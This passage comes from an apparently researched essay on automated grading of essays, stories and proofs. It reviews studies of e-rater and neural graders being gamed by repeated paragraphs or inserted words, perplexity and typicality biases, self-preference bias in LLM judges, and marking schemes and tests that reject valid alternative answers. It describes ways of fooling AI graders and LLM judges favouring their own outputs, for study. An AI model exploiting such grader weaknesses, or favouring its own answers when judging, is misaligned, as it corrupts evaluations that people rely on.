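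False highs were clearly easier to produce than false lows. A writer who wants a false high only has to supply the proxies, which can be done by pasting a paragraph five times. A false low requires an essay that trained readers admire but that lacks the features of most admired essays, and few people can write one on request. The readers' average marks for the whole set were only 3.22 and 3.26, so many of the attempts were probably marked too low by readers for e-rater to score them much lower. Compression would also have helped the writers who aimed for a false high, because it raises the mark of almost any bad essay, even one that uses no trick.

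The 14 failed attempts at a false low are therefore poor evidence that e-rater marked unusual good work correctly. Some of those essays may not have been very good. A better test would count only essays that the readers gave a 5 or 6. In four of the ten successful attempts, e-rater was too low by only half a mark, which means little when the average of two human marks can fall on a half. The three essays that e-rater marked two points too low show that serious false lows were possible, but they are too few to estimate a rate.

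Essays written to beat a machine also cannot show how often it misjudges sincere ones. These writers knew how e-rater worked and aimed at its weak points, whereas a pupil who chooses to write a logbook is trying to answer the question well. Jones's placement essays were sincere, and they show a similar imbalance. Jones lists 23 as anomalous, and the program's mark was higher than the readers' for 20 of them and lower for three, each time by one mark. But Jones was looking mainly for language problems that the program had missed, which would make false highs more likely to be listed.

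### Stand-ins that nobody chose

A neural grader learns its own features, and these can also be stand-ins for quality. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, examined three neural graders on eight school essay questions. They estimated how much each word contributed to the mark and deleted words, starting with those that contributed least. With a quarter of the words gone, a grader built on the language model BERT kept at least 95 per cent of its original QWK, though the sentences were no longer grammatical. The other two graders tolerated even more deletions. In another test, adding three words to a 350-word essay could shift the mark by half the scale. The added words had often appeared in training essays with a particular mark.

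Today's language models can follow an argument far better than these older, smaller graders, but their marks may still depend heavily on the surface of the prose. Corsi and colleagues checked for this on the 608 university assignments they had held back. They measured 33 features of each text, including vocabulary, readability, sentence structure, errors and word count, and combined them into six components. They then tested how well these components, together with the university an assignment came from, predicted its mark.

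The components and the university explained 38.5 per cent of the variance in the three models' combined marks but only 11.1 per cent of the variance in the human marks. Averaging the three models accounts for a little of this difference, since the figure for each model alone was between 32.0 and 36.5 per cent. Five of the 33 features correlated reliably with the human marks, and 20 did with the combined machine marks.

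Three components were clearly related to the marks. Corsi and colleagues' coefficients imply roughly the following differences, in marks out of 100, between two assignments one standard deviation apart on a component.

| Component | Human mark | Combined machine mark |
|---|---|---|
| Length and density of information | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Richness of vocabulary | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Sentence complexity and readability | 0.0 | 0.9 |

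Only the machines' marks depended detectably on sentence complexity. If a higher value on this component means more complex sentences, as its name suggests, an assignment with sentences two standard deviations simpler than average would lose nearly two marks when graded by the machines and none when graded by humans. That loss alone would rarely change a degree class, and it is much smaller than the 11.9 marks that the machines took off First-class work on average.

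Surface features accounted for 38.5 per cent of the variance in machine marks and 11.1 per cent in human marks, but they shifted the marks by about the same amount. By the rough calculation made earlier, the machine marks had about 0.58 of the human spread, and so only about a third of the variance. Thirty-eight per cent of a third is about 13 per cent of the human variance, which is close to 11.1. The percentages differ mainly because human marks varied much more for reasons unrelated to these features. A plainly written assignment with an outstanding argument could lose a few marks for its style from either kind of marker, but a human was more likely to make up the loss with marks for the argument.

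The result also varied between universities. Machine marks had the stronger correlation for 29 of the 33 features at Manchester Metropolitan and 27 at Cambridge, but for only 14 at Nottingham. Because the study is correlational, it cannot show whether the models responded to complex sentences themselves or to something else that tends to come with them.

### Short essays, small errors and grammar

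Language models do not simply repeat the older graders' preference for length. Mathew and colleagues read essays on which models and human markers disagreed strongly. The models had often been generous to short, undeveloped essays that at least addressed the question, and harsh on longer, well-developed essays with small mistakes in spelling or grammar, which they criticised in their feedback. An automatic checker found errors in every essay to which the human markers had given the top mark. (It may have overcounted in two of the three sets, where the compilers had replaced names with tags such as "@PERSON1".)

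Mathew and colleagues suggest that human markers forgive small errors when the content is good, but note that they cannot test this with their data. Compression, in which a grader pulls all marks towards the middle, could produce much the same pattern. In one set they examined closely, human marks rose steeply with length, so a grader that compressed marks would mark short essays too high and long ones too low, even if it paid no attention to length or spelling. Researchers could separate the explanations by adding spelling errors to copies of the same essay and seeing how far the marks fell.

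Kucia and colleagues provide more direct evidence that machine graders can mark language too harshly. Their best model, Llama 3.1 70B, marked essays by English learners on six traits, each from 1 to 5. When the prompt only named the traits, its marks averaged 1.04 points too low for grammar and 1.05 too low for conventions such as spelling and punctuation, but only 0.12 too low for cohesion. On another collection of learners' essays, it marked language half a point too low and content slightly too high. Giving the model the full rubric did not remove the harshness.

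One possible reason is that the prompts did not say the writers were learners. Human markers often adjust their expectations for learners, and Kucia and colleagues suggest that the model may have applied a native speaker's standard instead. The harshness does not necessarily extend to overall marks. On ASAP 2.0, where the model had the full rubric and gave one mark for the whole essay, its marks were only 0.05 points too low on average.

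If a grader takes one point off every essay for grammar, an examination board can add the point back. Kucia and colleagues found that as few as five essays were often enough to detect such consistent errors. But adding a point to every essay would not help a writer whose deliberate choices the grader counts as mistakes. If the driver writes in note form, as people do in logbooks, a strict grader could treat every entry as a string of incomplete sentences.

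### Whether human markers use the same signals

Defenders of machine marking can answer that people also give higher marks to long, fluent and correct essays. The evidence on length largely supports them. Corsi and colleagues found that length and density of information counted slightly more in human marks than in machine marks. Kucia and colleagues compared how closely human and machine marks followed word count in three collections and found no consistent difference.

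| Collection | Correlation of length with human marks | Correlation of length with Llama 3.1 70B's marks |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, American school essays | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS, learners of English | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE, learners of English | 0.18 | 0.33 |

Kucia and colleagues interpret the first row as a sign that the model avoided a human tendency to confuse length with quality. But if longer essays usually argued better, a marker who cared only about argument would also tend to give them higher marks. Length and quality rise together in ordinary essays, so correlations on those essays cannot show whether a marker rewards length or quality.

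*Stumping E-Rater* comes closer to a real test because its writers deliberately separated the proxies from quality. If the human readers had relied on the same signals as e-rater, the repeated paragraphs would have misled them too. Instead, they agreed closely with each other and poorly with the machine. People may use length as a rough guide only when nothing contradicts it. The tricks were crude, though, and a reader who notices a paragraph pasted in five times might still undervalue a good essay for being short.

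Evidence from outside the examination supports the same conclusion, but weakly. *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring* (2000), by the same team as *Stumping E-Rater*, compared GRE essay marks with other signs of the same students' writing ability. E-rater always gives the same essay the same mark, so if it measured what a human marker measures, without the human's random error, its marks should have matched these other signs more closely than human marks did. They matched most of them slightly less closely. For samples of the students' undergraduate writing, marked by trained essay raters, the correlation was 0.31 for one human marker and 0.24 for e-rater. When professors had graded the samples, the correlations were 0.13 and 0.12. Part of the human advantage may therefore come from a taste that trained essay raters share.

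In the figures from Corsi and colleagues, about 89 per cent of the variance in the human marks was unrelated to the surface features or the university, but some of that is marker error. If two markers' marks would correlate at 0.7, error makes up about 30 per cent of the variance, which leaves roughly 59 per cent as consistent judgement that the features do not explain. At 0.47, the lowest correlation in the 1997 study for compulsory units of a psychology degree, that share falls to 36 per cent, and it would be smaller still at the lower correlations found on some optional units. The variance in the machine marks that was unrelated to the features or the university equals about 21 per cent of the total variance in the human marks. So unless the human markers agreed very poorly, they responded consistently to more than the models did. These figures cannot show how much of the difference was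 insight into the argument and how much was convention shared by markers in the same department.

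## Do language-model graders prefer familiar writing?

A language-model grader might also use predictability as a stand-in for quality because of how it was trained. The model first learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Developers then train it on human preferences between answers, and people may prefer familiar writing. The grader might therefore mark down good work because its text is hard to predict. Researchers have tested this idea mostly on chatbot answers and short stories, with conflicting results.

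### Measuring surprise

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a particular model. As the model reads, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. For a text of N tokens,

$$\text{perplexity}=(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_N)^{-1/N}$$

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token that actually appeared, p₂ the probability it gave to the second after reading the first, and so on. A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicted every token with certainty. A perplexity of 10 means that it was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

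Suppose a model assigns the tokens in a four-token phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2. These multiply to 0.01, so the perplexity is 0.01 to the power of −1/4, or about 3.2. If the writer replaces the last token with one that had a probability of 0.002, the perplexity rises to 10. In a 400-token essay, the same replacement would raise it by only about 1 per cent.

Perplexity therefore measures how predictable the wording is on average, and one brilliant idea barely changes it. An unusual form may not raise it much either. After a few entries of the driver's logbook, a model would predict more dates, short sentences and delivery times. The logbook could easily have a lower perplexity than a conventional essay with ornate phrasing, and a grader that rewarded predictable wording would then give it a good score.

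A story's perplexity also depends on the text that comes before it. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, scored a one-word story, "Silence", by itself and got a perplexity of about 490, because the model had no earlier text to predict the word from. They solved the problem by putting the writing prompt before every story.

### Preferences for typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the human preferences used in training contain a "typicality bias". They draw on psychological research which suggests that people like what they have met before and tend to judge easily processed text as truer and better. In their model, the reward that a rater gives to answer y to question x is

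$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon$$

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref is the probability that a base model (one trained only to predict text) gives to the answer, and ε is noise. If α is positive, raters favour the more typical of two equally useful answers.

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers that humans had rated equally correct, checking which answer in each pair was rated more helpful overall. They got an α of 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. At 0.57, a one-unit advantage in log-likelihood multiplies an answer's odds of being preferred by about 1.8. But α may partly measure clarity, because a clear answer is both more helpful than an equally correct but muddled one and easier to predict.

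Zhang and colleagues show that this bias leads training to raise the base model's probabilities to the power of γ = 1 + α/β, where α is the strength of the bias and β is how strongly training holds the model close to its original behaviour. With a γ of 2, an answer that was three times as likely as an equally good rival becomes nine times as likely. This derivation explains why trained models tend to write alike, but it does not show that the same models, used as graders, will reward typical writing by other people.

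### Choices between chatbot answers

The best-known evidence about grading comes from *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024), which used 33,000 chatbot conversations, each with two answers from different models and a human verdict on which was better. GPT-4 favoured its own answers. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, its verdict matched theirs 94.5 per cent of the time, but when they preferred the other model's, it matched only 42.5 per cent.

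Wataoka and colleagues suspected that models favour their own answers because those answers have low perplexity, meaning that the model can easily predict their wording. They could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they tested six older open models. For four of the six, the model's choice between two answers depended more strongly on perplexity than people's choices did. For most of them, it made little difference whether the model had written one of the answers itself. Several Llama models, tested afterwards, also followed perplexity more closely than people did.

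The comparison with people is important because low-perplexity answers may simply be better, but it does not completely solve this problem. Human verdicts contain random error, which weakens their relation to perplexity. A more consistent grader with the same taste would therefore seem to follow perplexity more closely than people do.

Later studies suggest that familiarity is at most part of the explanation. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examined graders' preference for answers from their own model family. These answers had an average perplexity of about 2 for the grader, compared with about 4 for answers from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the same-family preference by 61 per cent. The paper warns against concluding that familiarity causes 61 per cent of the preference, since something else could make an answer both easier to predict and more highly rated.

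In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had graders choose between a right and a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, one in English and the other in another language. Most graders tended to favour English. When a multilingual grader chose between English and Chinese answers, the correlation between its preference and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9 to 16 per cent of the variation in its preference. The grader still favoured English when the two answers were equally predictable. Graders can therefore be biased towards a familiar kind of text in a way that perplexity does not capture.

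### Stories by people and by machines

Creative writing seems a better test, because originality is part of what makes a story good. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 stories that people had posted on an online writing forum and 100 written by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, and 115 human readers rated the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities without being told who had written them. The table shows the average ratings for four of these qualities.

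| | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Llama, human stories | Llama, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

Readers saw no reliable difference between human and AI stories on any of these four qualities. Llama favoured the AI stories on all eleven qualities and gave every AI story a 5 for creativity. It still rated the human stories far higher than readers did. Llama was therefore over-marking nearly everything, and the human stories lost only in comparison with the AI ones, which would matter in a competition or an examination marked on a curve.

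Across human and AI stories combined, Llama's ratings on all eleven qualities, including originality and surprise, fell as perplexity rose. Among the AI stories alone, the relation was very weak and slightly positive. Among the human stories it was negative, but the readers also tended to give less predictable human stories lower ratings. Confused or clumsy writing may have lowered both sets of ratings, so the combined result is not clear evidence for the familiarity hypothesis.

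Each story had only about two human ratings, so the readers' average scores are imprecise. Also, 91 per cent of the readers were native Italian speakers, and Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories into Italian. Some readers may therefore have read the human stories in Gemini's prose, which could have hidden a real difference in style between the human and AI stories.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, report what seems a much worse failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated 150 story plots by people, which the researchers labelled creative, and 150 by language models, which they labelled uncreative. They counted a plot as recognised as creative if Claude gave it at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. Only three of the human plots (2 per cent) and none of the machine plots met that standard.

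Yet the same grader gave the human plots a higher average score, 2.69 compared with 2.02 for the machine plots. The standard deviations were 0.76 and 0.55, so if the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random human plot would outscore a random machine plot about 76 per cent of the time. People comparing 100 pairs of plots chose the human one in 88. So the grader usually ranked human plots higher, as people did, and the 2 per cent figure mostly reflects how rarely it gave a 4.

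The plots also had nearly the same average perplexity, 7.03 for people and 7.36 for machines, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of familiarity. A smaller check by Lu and colleagues tests this more directly because it used summaries of the same film plots, taken from three websites. The most predictable version, with a perplexity of 9.56, got the lowest average score, 2.65, while the versions with perplexities of 10.09 and 10.87 both got 2.85. This is the opposite of what we would expect if graders preferred familiar writing, but the differences are small compared with the spread of scores.

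Graders can also share a strong preference for less predictable text. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories from reasoning models, which work through a task before answering, with stories from other models. Five grader set-ups preferred the reasoning models' stories in 87 to 99 per cent of decisive comparisons, compared with only 58 per cent of human votes. These stories were less predictable to Llama 3.1 70B, one of the graders, as measured by perplexity. The paper links the preference partly to surface style, so a grader may favour a polished style whether or not the wording is predictable.

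### Following graders through training

If training on human preferences makes models favor familiar writing, they should favor it more as training proceeds. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with two small open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, each with 7 billion parameters. For each family, they used the base model, a later version trained to imitate example answers, and a still later version trained on preferences. OLMo-2 also had a final version trained further on tasks with checkable answers.

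Every version wrote very short stories. Training made the stories more predictable to the other family's base model. Average surprise per token (the logarithm of perplexity) fell by 7 to 9 per cent for OLMo-2 and 24 to 25 per cent for Zephyr. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' argument about how models write.

Every version then graded 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers asked which story was "better" and recorded the probability the model gave each choice. They estimated how this probability changed with predictability when the stories were equally long. The table shows their estimates, converted into percentage points, for a pair with an average difference in predictability. A positive number means the grader leaned towards the more predictable story.

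| Grader | Lean towards the predictable story | Chose the intact story over a scrambled copy, asked for "better" | The same, asked for "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | +2.3 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2, after imitation | +1.9 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2, after preference training | +2.6 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2, final | +2.8 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr, base | −0.8 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr, after imitation | −0.8 | 88% | 13% |
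| Zephyr, after preference training | −2.5 | 98% | 40% |

OLMo-2's lean towards predictable stories grew by only half a point between the base and final versions, and Zephyr's shrank. The study used only ten prompts, so these estimates are uncertain. Training could have increased a grader's lean by as much as 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the pairs that differed most, based on the upper 95 per cent confidence bound.

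These limits concern the change that training caused. OLMo-2's base model already slightly favoured predictable stories, which is consistent with a small preference learned from predicting text. The design also paired stories from different training stages, so a grader that seemed to favour unpredictable stories might have favoured those from a particular stage. Nik Khah and Bahreini therefore claim only that they found no clear growth in the preference, and do not claim to know its direction.

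The last column of the table shows a much larger effect. As a basic check, the researchers showed each grader a story and the same words in random order. Both base models nearly always chose the real story when asked which was "more creative", but every trained version failed. Most of them tended to choose whichever text came first. The version of Zephyr trained to imitate answers chose the scrambled text 87 per cent of the time, perhaps because it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual". When asked which text was "better", all seven versions passed.

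An examination board that added a creativity criterion to its rubric could therefore make a small grader less reliable, even though the criterion was meant to benefit work like the logbook. A grader that chose whichever text came first would add noise, and one that rewarded strangeness alone would score nonsense too highly.

### Recognising novelty that experts value

Stronger models can sometimes recognise good novelty. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 26 professional writers read passages closely and judged whether individual expressions made sense by themselves, worked in context and were novel. The study collected 8,618 of these judgements and counted an expression as creative only if it met all three conditions.

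The researchers measured how rare each expression's word sequences were in trillions of words of training text, using a form of perplexity based on counts. Rarer expressions were more likely to be creative, but those in the rarest quarter were still judged not creative about 91 per cent of the time. Of the creative expressions, 8 per cent were in the most common quarter. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which uses ordinary words but worked well in its passage.

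GPT-5 was then given a few marked examples and asked to find the expressions that the writers had judged novel. It scored about 41 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of novel expressions found with the share of its choices that were right. Random choices scored about 10. GPT-5 was much worse at finding expressions that did not fit their context, scoring about 14.

Saakyan and colleagues next used GPT-5 on 450 comparisons from another collection, in which expert writers had chosen between trained writers' and language models' imitations of famous authors. The experts were more likely to prefer the passage in which GPT-5 found more novelty per word (odds ratio 1.88). A grader that could only reward familiarity would not produce such useful novelty scores.

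But GPT-5 was counting novel expressions, not giving an overall mark. A model could correctly identify an original phrase and still give the passage a low mark for clarity or organisation. The result shows that the model can identify valuable novelty, but not how much it would use that ability when given an ordinary grading prompt.

### Holding quality fixed

A fair test needs pieces of work that are equally good but differ in predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce such pairs with the fully trained Zephyr model, but none of their three methods worked.

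The two researchers first asked the model for a story that it would consider improbable, but the stories it wrote were no less predictable than ordinary ones. They then raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often. This roughly doubled the stories' perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is to a model. The researchers then rated four high-temperature stories and four ordinary ones for coherence, without knowing which were which. The high-temperature stories got 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5, while the ordinary ones all got 5. In one of the high-temperature stories, a river appears on a map, then has not existed for centuries, and later has been erased.

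Finally, the researchers paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. The average gap was much smaller, with perplexity about 19 per cent higher for the less predictable stories. They rated four of the most extreme pairs and gave two of the less predictable stories scores of only 1 and 2 because their plots did not make sense. They preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs they rated in total. A grader with the same preference could have been right, but they did not show these pairs to any grader.

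Researchers could avoid having to create strange but good stories by collecting human-written essays with similar human marks and checking whether a grader gives lower marks to the more surprising ones. But a single human mark measures quality imperfectly. Suppose two markers' marks correlate at 0.7, and quality and surprise correlate at −0.3. If researchers compare essays that one marker scored the same, even a perfect grader will appear to take off about 0.1 standard deviations for each standard deviation of surprise. This is because the more surprising essays in that group are slightly worse on average, so the perfect grader gives them slightly lower marks.

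Averaging nine markers would reduce this false penalty to about 0.015, so the French examination essays that Wilkens and colleagues describe, which each had at least nine markers, would suit such a test much better than most collections. Extra markers would not remove a bias that they all share. If human markers also undervalue surprising work, a grader with the same bias would look fair.

### Stronger graders and longer work

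None of these studies settles how the strongest models of late 2026 grade essays. The clearest evidence against the hypothesis comes from 7-billion-parameter models that chose between two texts without a rubric or a chance to reason first. These models could not reliably detect when a story answered the wrong prompt, so they probably missed much of what makes writing good. A stronger model may recognize why a surprising passage works. It may also predict good unusual writing better, which would make that writing less surprising to it.

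More capable graders do not necessarily share human taste, however. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* reports that its automatic grading method had agreed well with people on an earlier set of stories but disagreed sharply with them on stories by newer models. A board that kept the same grader would still need to repeat its checks when the writing changed.

Testing a commercial model is also harder if its developer does not release the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. Researchers can measure surprise with an open model instead, but the result depends on which model they choose. Nik Khah and Bahreini asked graders to pick the "more creative" story. One grader's estimated preference for less predictable stories fell from 0.120 to 0.029 on their scale when they changed the model that measured surprise.

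The stories in the two main creative-writing experiments were also short. Nik Khah and Bahreini graded stories of at most 220 tokens, and Tutone and colleagues collected AI stories of 200 to 500 words. A longer essay may be surprising in the structure of its argument, which average perplexity hardly reflects. A test on work like the logbook would have to vary form and wording separately. For example, skilled writers could make the same case as a logbook and as a conventional essay, each in both plain and unexpected language. Several readers would need to confirm that the four versions were equally good before any grader marked them.

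## When the answer differs from the model solution

Many graders compare work with a reference answer, which may be a model solution, a marking scheme or a set of tests. This helps them catch more mistakes. But the reference is based on the correct answers its writer had in mind, and a different kind of correct answer may not match it.

The simplest method, exact matching, extracts the final answer and checks whether it is identical to the reference, so it rejects 0.5 if the reference is 1/2. Most answer checkers therefore convert both answers to a standard form first, but their rules cover only the variations that their developers anticipated. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the mistakes of a widely used checker for mathematics. The most common causes were ordinary words in the answer or the reference, differences in formatting, and differences in notation, such as an interval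 in place of an inequality.

Other graders measure how similar an answer is to a model answer. Suppose the question is why ice floats, and the model answer is "Ice is less dense than water". A simple grader counts the words in each text and calculates the cosine between the two lists of counts. "Water expands when it freezes" is a correct explanation, but it shares only one word with the model answer and gets a cosine of 0.18. The wrong answer "Water is less dense than ice" gets a perfect 1 because it uses exactly the same words as the model answer. A language model can compare meanings instead of words, which should help with paraphrases, but an answer that gives a different correct reason still has a different meaning.

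A language model can also grade with a marking scheme that awards points for particular steps. This allows credit for incomplete work, but a correct solution may not contain those steps.

For computer programs, the reference is usually a set of tests. The grader runs the program and checks what it does, so in principle the tests accept any program that works. But some tests also check details that aren't in the task description, such as the name of a function.

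### Two proofs and one marking scheme

Suppose an examination asks pupils to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every positive whole number n. One proof factors the expression:

$$n^3-n=(n-1)\,n\,(n+1)$$

These are three consecutive numbers. At least one of them is even and one is a multiple of 3, so their product is divisible by 6.

Another proof uses induction, which shows that a statement is true for 1 and that it stays true from each number to the next. When n is 1, the expression is 0, which is divisible by 6. Moving from n to n + 1 increases it by

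$$\big[(n+1)^3-(n+1)\big]-\big[n^3-n\big]=3n(n+1)$$

Either n or n + 1 is even, so the increase is always divisible by 6, and so is the expression.

Both proofs are complete. The table applies a marking scheme written for the factoring proof.

| Step in the scheme | Points | Factoring proof | Induction proof, read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors the expression into (n − 1)n(n + 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
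| Notes that one of the consecutive numbers is even | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Notes that one of them is a multiple of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Concludes that the expression is divisible by 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **7** | **7** | **3** |

The examiner could fix this by adding a rule that any complete proof earns 7, but that would not help a pupil who works out the increase, 3n(n + 1), and then gets stuck. That pupil has done much of an induction proof but earns nothing for it under the scheme. Similarly, the driver's logbook would lose points under a scheme that rewards a thesis statement.

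Real schemes can have the same weakness. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write marking schemes from reference solutions to competition problems. Experts judged about 85 per cent of them reasonable and of high quality, but observed that the schemes usually gave partial credit for following the official solution's approach. For one problem, the official human-written scheme instead based partial credit on how strong a result the student proved, whatever the method.

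In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied how a language model marks students' proofs. They sampled 30 submissions, each with five linked parts, for the hardest proof question on an undergraduate computer science assignment. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and a system built on OpenAI's o3-mini each marked every submission. The system had the rubric and the instructor's solution. Two copies of the model marked the work independently, and a third chose the better result. The table shows how often two graders chose the same rubric level.

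| | The two assistants | Graduate assistant and model | Undergraduate assistant and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of solution, all parts | 87% | 67% | 63% |
| Quality of writing, all parts | 95% | 82% | 79% |
| Quality of solution, last part only | 93% | 33% | 33% |

Mahinpei and colleagues then read the submissions on which the graders disagreed. The model had often found a real mistake but penalised it more heavily than the assistants did. It also took off marks for missing steps that the course allowed students to skip. Sometimes it compared a student's work directly with the instructor's solution and lowered the mark because the approach was very different.

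This is direct evidence that the problem in the worked example happens with real students. But the study does not report how often it happened, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from unusual approaches and how much from general strictness. It also covered only one question in one course, and o3-mini is far behind the best models of late 2026. Running the same model without the instructor's solution would have shown whether that solution caused the lower marks.

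### What happens without a reference

Ma and colleagues did make that kind of comparison, using 435 proofs that AI models had written for 145 competition problems. Experts marked each proof from 0 to 7 and were told to give full credit to valid alternative methods. Language models then marked the same proofs with different amounts of reference material. The table shows the results for o3, the strongest grader overall.

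| Material given to o3 | Mean absolute error | Average machine mark minus expert mark |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.68 | +0.92 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 |

Without reference material, o3 over-marked poor proofs (those experts scored 0 to 2) by an average of 1.7 points. On one problem from the Putnam, an American university competition, it gave a proof 7 as essentially correct. With the reference material, it gave the same proof 1 because a central inequality could fail. The researchers inspected the 20 proofs on which the two versions disagreed most and found that 80 per cent were polished but had fundamental errors.

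Among proofs that experts gave 5 to 7, o3 awarded on average 0.8 points more with the reference material than without it. A reference can therefore help a grader recognise good work as well as catch bad work.

This average could still hide a loss for unusual proofs, because the study does not report separate results for good proofs that departed from the reference. Ma and colleagues inspected 50 proofs on which their final grader, which combined five runs of o3, had made large errors. When it marked a proof too low, the common reasons were that it penalised a false start the proof later abandoned, counted one flaw twice, or required justification for a trivial step. An unfamiliar method was not among these reasons. This is somewhat reassuring, but a sample of 50 could easily contain few or no unusual proofs.

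The instructions that come with a marking scheme also matter. Ma and colleagues compared a flexible prompt, which told the grader to give equal credit for valid alternatives, with a strict one, which told it to penalise any departure from the scheme. The flexible prompt worked better for o3, with a mean absolute error of 0.96 compared with 1.10. The strict prompt worked better for two weaker graders, reducing the error from 1.34 to 1.23 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 1.37 to 1.27 for o4-mini, probably because both had been marking too generously. An examination board that used a weaker grader and chose its prompt by average error alone would therefore choose the one that penalises different methods.

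In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) faced this choice when they needed a grader to train a small model to write proofs. They tested five prompts on 438 proofs with human marks. The strict prompt had an average error of 1.21 and the flexible one 1.43, so they used the strict one. Their measure compared each proof with the average for its problem, so the strict prompt's lower error did not come just from lowering every mark. The strict prompt still contained a sentence telling the grader to credit valid alternative methods.

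A grader's agreement with experts also depends on using the experts' own marking scheme. When Ma and colleagues instead gave o3 a newly generated scheme for each problem, its error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 with schemes written by Gemini and to 1.20 with schemes written by o3 itself. Some of a grader's measured accuracy therefore comes from sharing the human markers' view of which steps deserve points. A proof that scores badly under one reasonable scheme might score better under another.

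Graders seem to need a reference less when they only have to decide whether a proof is correct. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs by AI models, each labelled correct or incorrect by experts. GPT-5 matched the experts' labels 90.8 per cent of the time, while two experts judging the same proof agreed 90.4 per cent of the time.

A grader could therefore first decide whether a proof is complete and correct, and use the marking scheme only for proofs that fail this test. Then a complete and correct proof by induction would get full marks whatever the scheme contained. Ma and colleagues tried a related method, in which the grader judged correctness and listed errors before giving a mark. It reduced o4-mini's error from 1.37 to 1.25 but increased o3's from 0.96 to 1.07. They did not measure its effect on unusual proofs.

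### Using several reference solutions

Another approach is to give the grader more than one correct solution. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) collected many solutions to each competition problem from an online forum. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, groups the solutions by method and finds the group closest to the proof it is marking. It breaks a reference solution from that group into steps, writes a marking scheme for them, and uses the scheme to mark the proof. In the example, it would compare an induction proof with another induction proof.

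The researchers tested the method on 385 AI-written proofs from the MathArena website and another 90 for problems proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

| Grader | QWK, MathArena | QWK, IMO problems |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Closest reference solution, no scheme | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Scheme written from the closest solution | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Scheme based on intermediate results reached | 0.73 | 0.71 |

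Most of the improvement came from adding the scheme. Mahdavi and colleagues did not test the same system with only one reference solution per problem, so it is unclear how much the choice of several solutions contributed. The grader with no reference could already separate complete proofs from incomplete ones, but it did badly because it gave too much credit to proofs that made little or no progress.

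A collection of several reference solutions will also miss methods that nobody has posted. Suppose it contains the factoring and induction proofs, and a pupil writes that (n − 1)n(n + 1)/6 is the number of ways to choose three people from a group of n + 1. That number must be whole, so n³ − n is divisible by 6. The proof is complete, but the grader would probably match it to the factoring proof, which contains the same product, and might then take off points because the pupil never mentions multiples of 3.

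### Tests that reject working programs

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that AI developers have widely used to compare models. Each task describes a problem in a real open-source project, and the model changes the code to fix it. The change counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, which the project's programmers wrote to go with their own solution.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4 per cent of the tasks. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required particular details of the code and rejected many working programs. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

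In one task, the program had to read Python type hints, notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The project's programmers had written a function called `get_annotation` to do this, and the tests imported it by name, but the task description never mentioned that name. A model that solved the problem with a differently named function failed before the tests could check what its program did.

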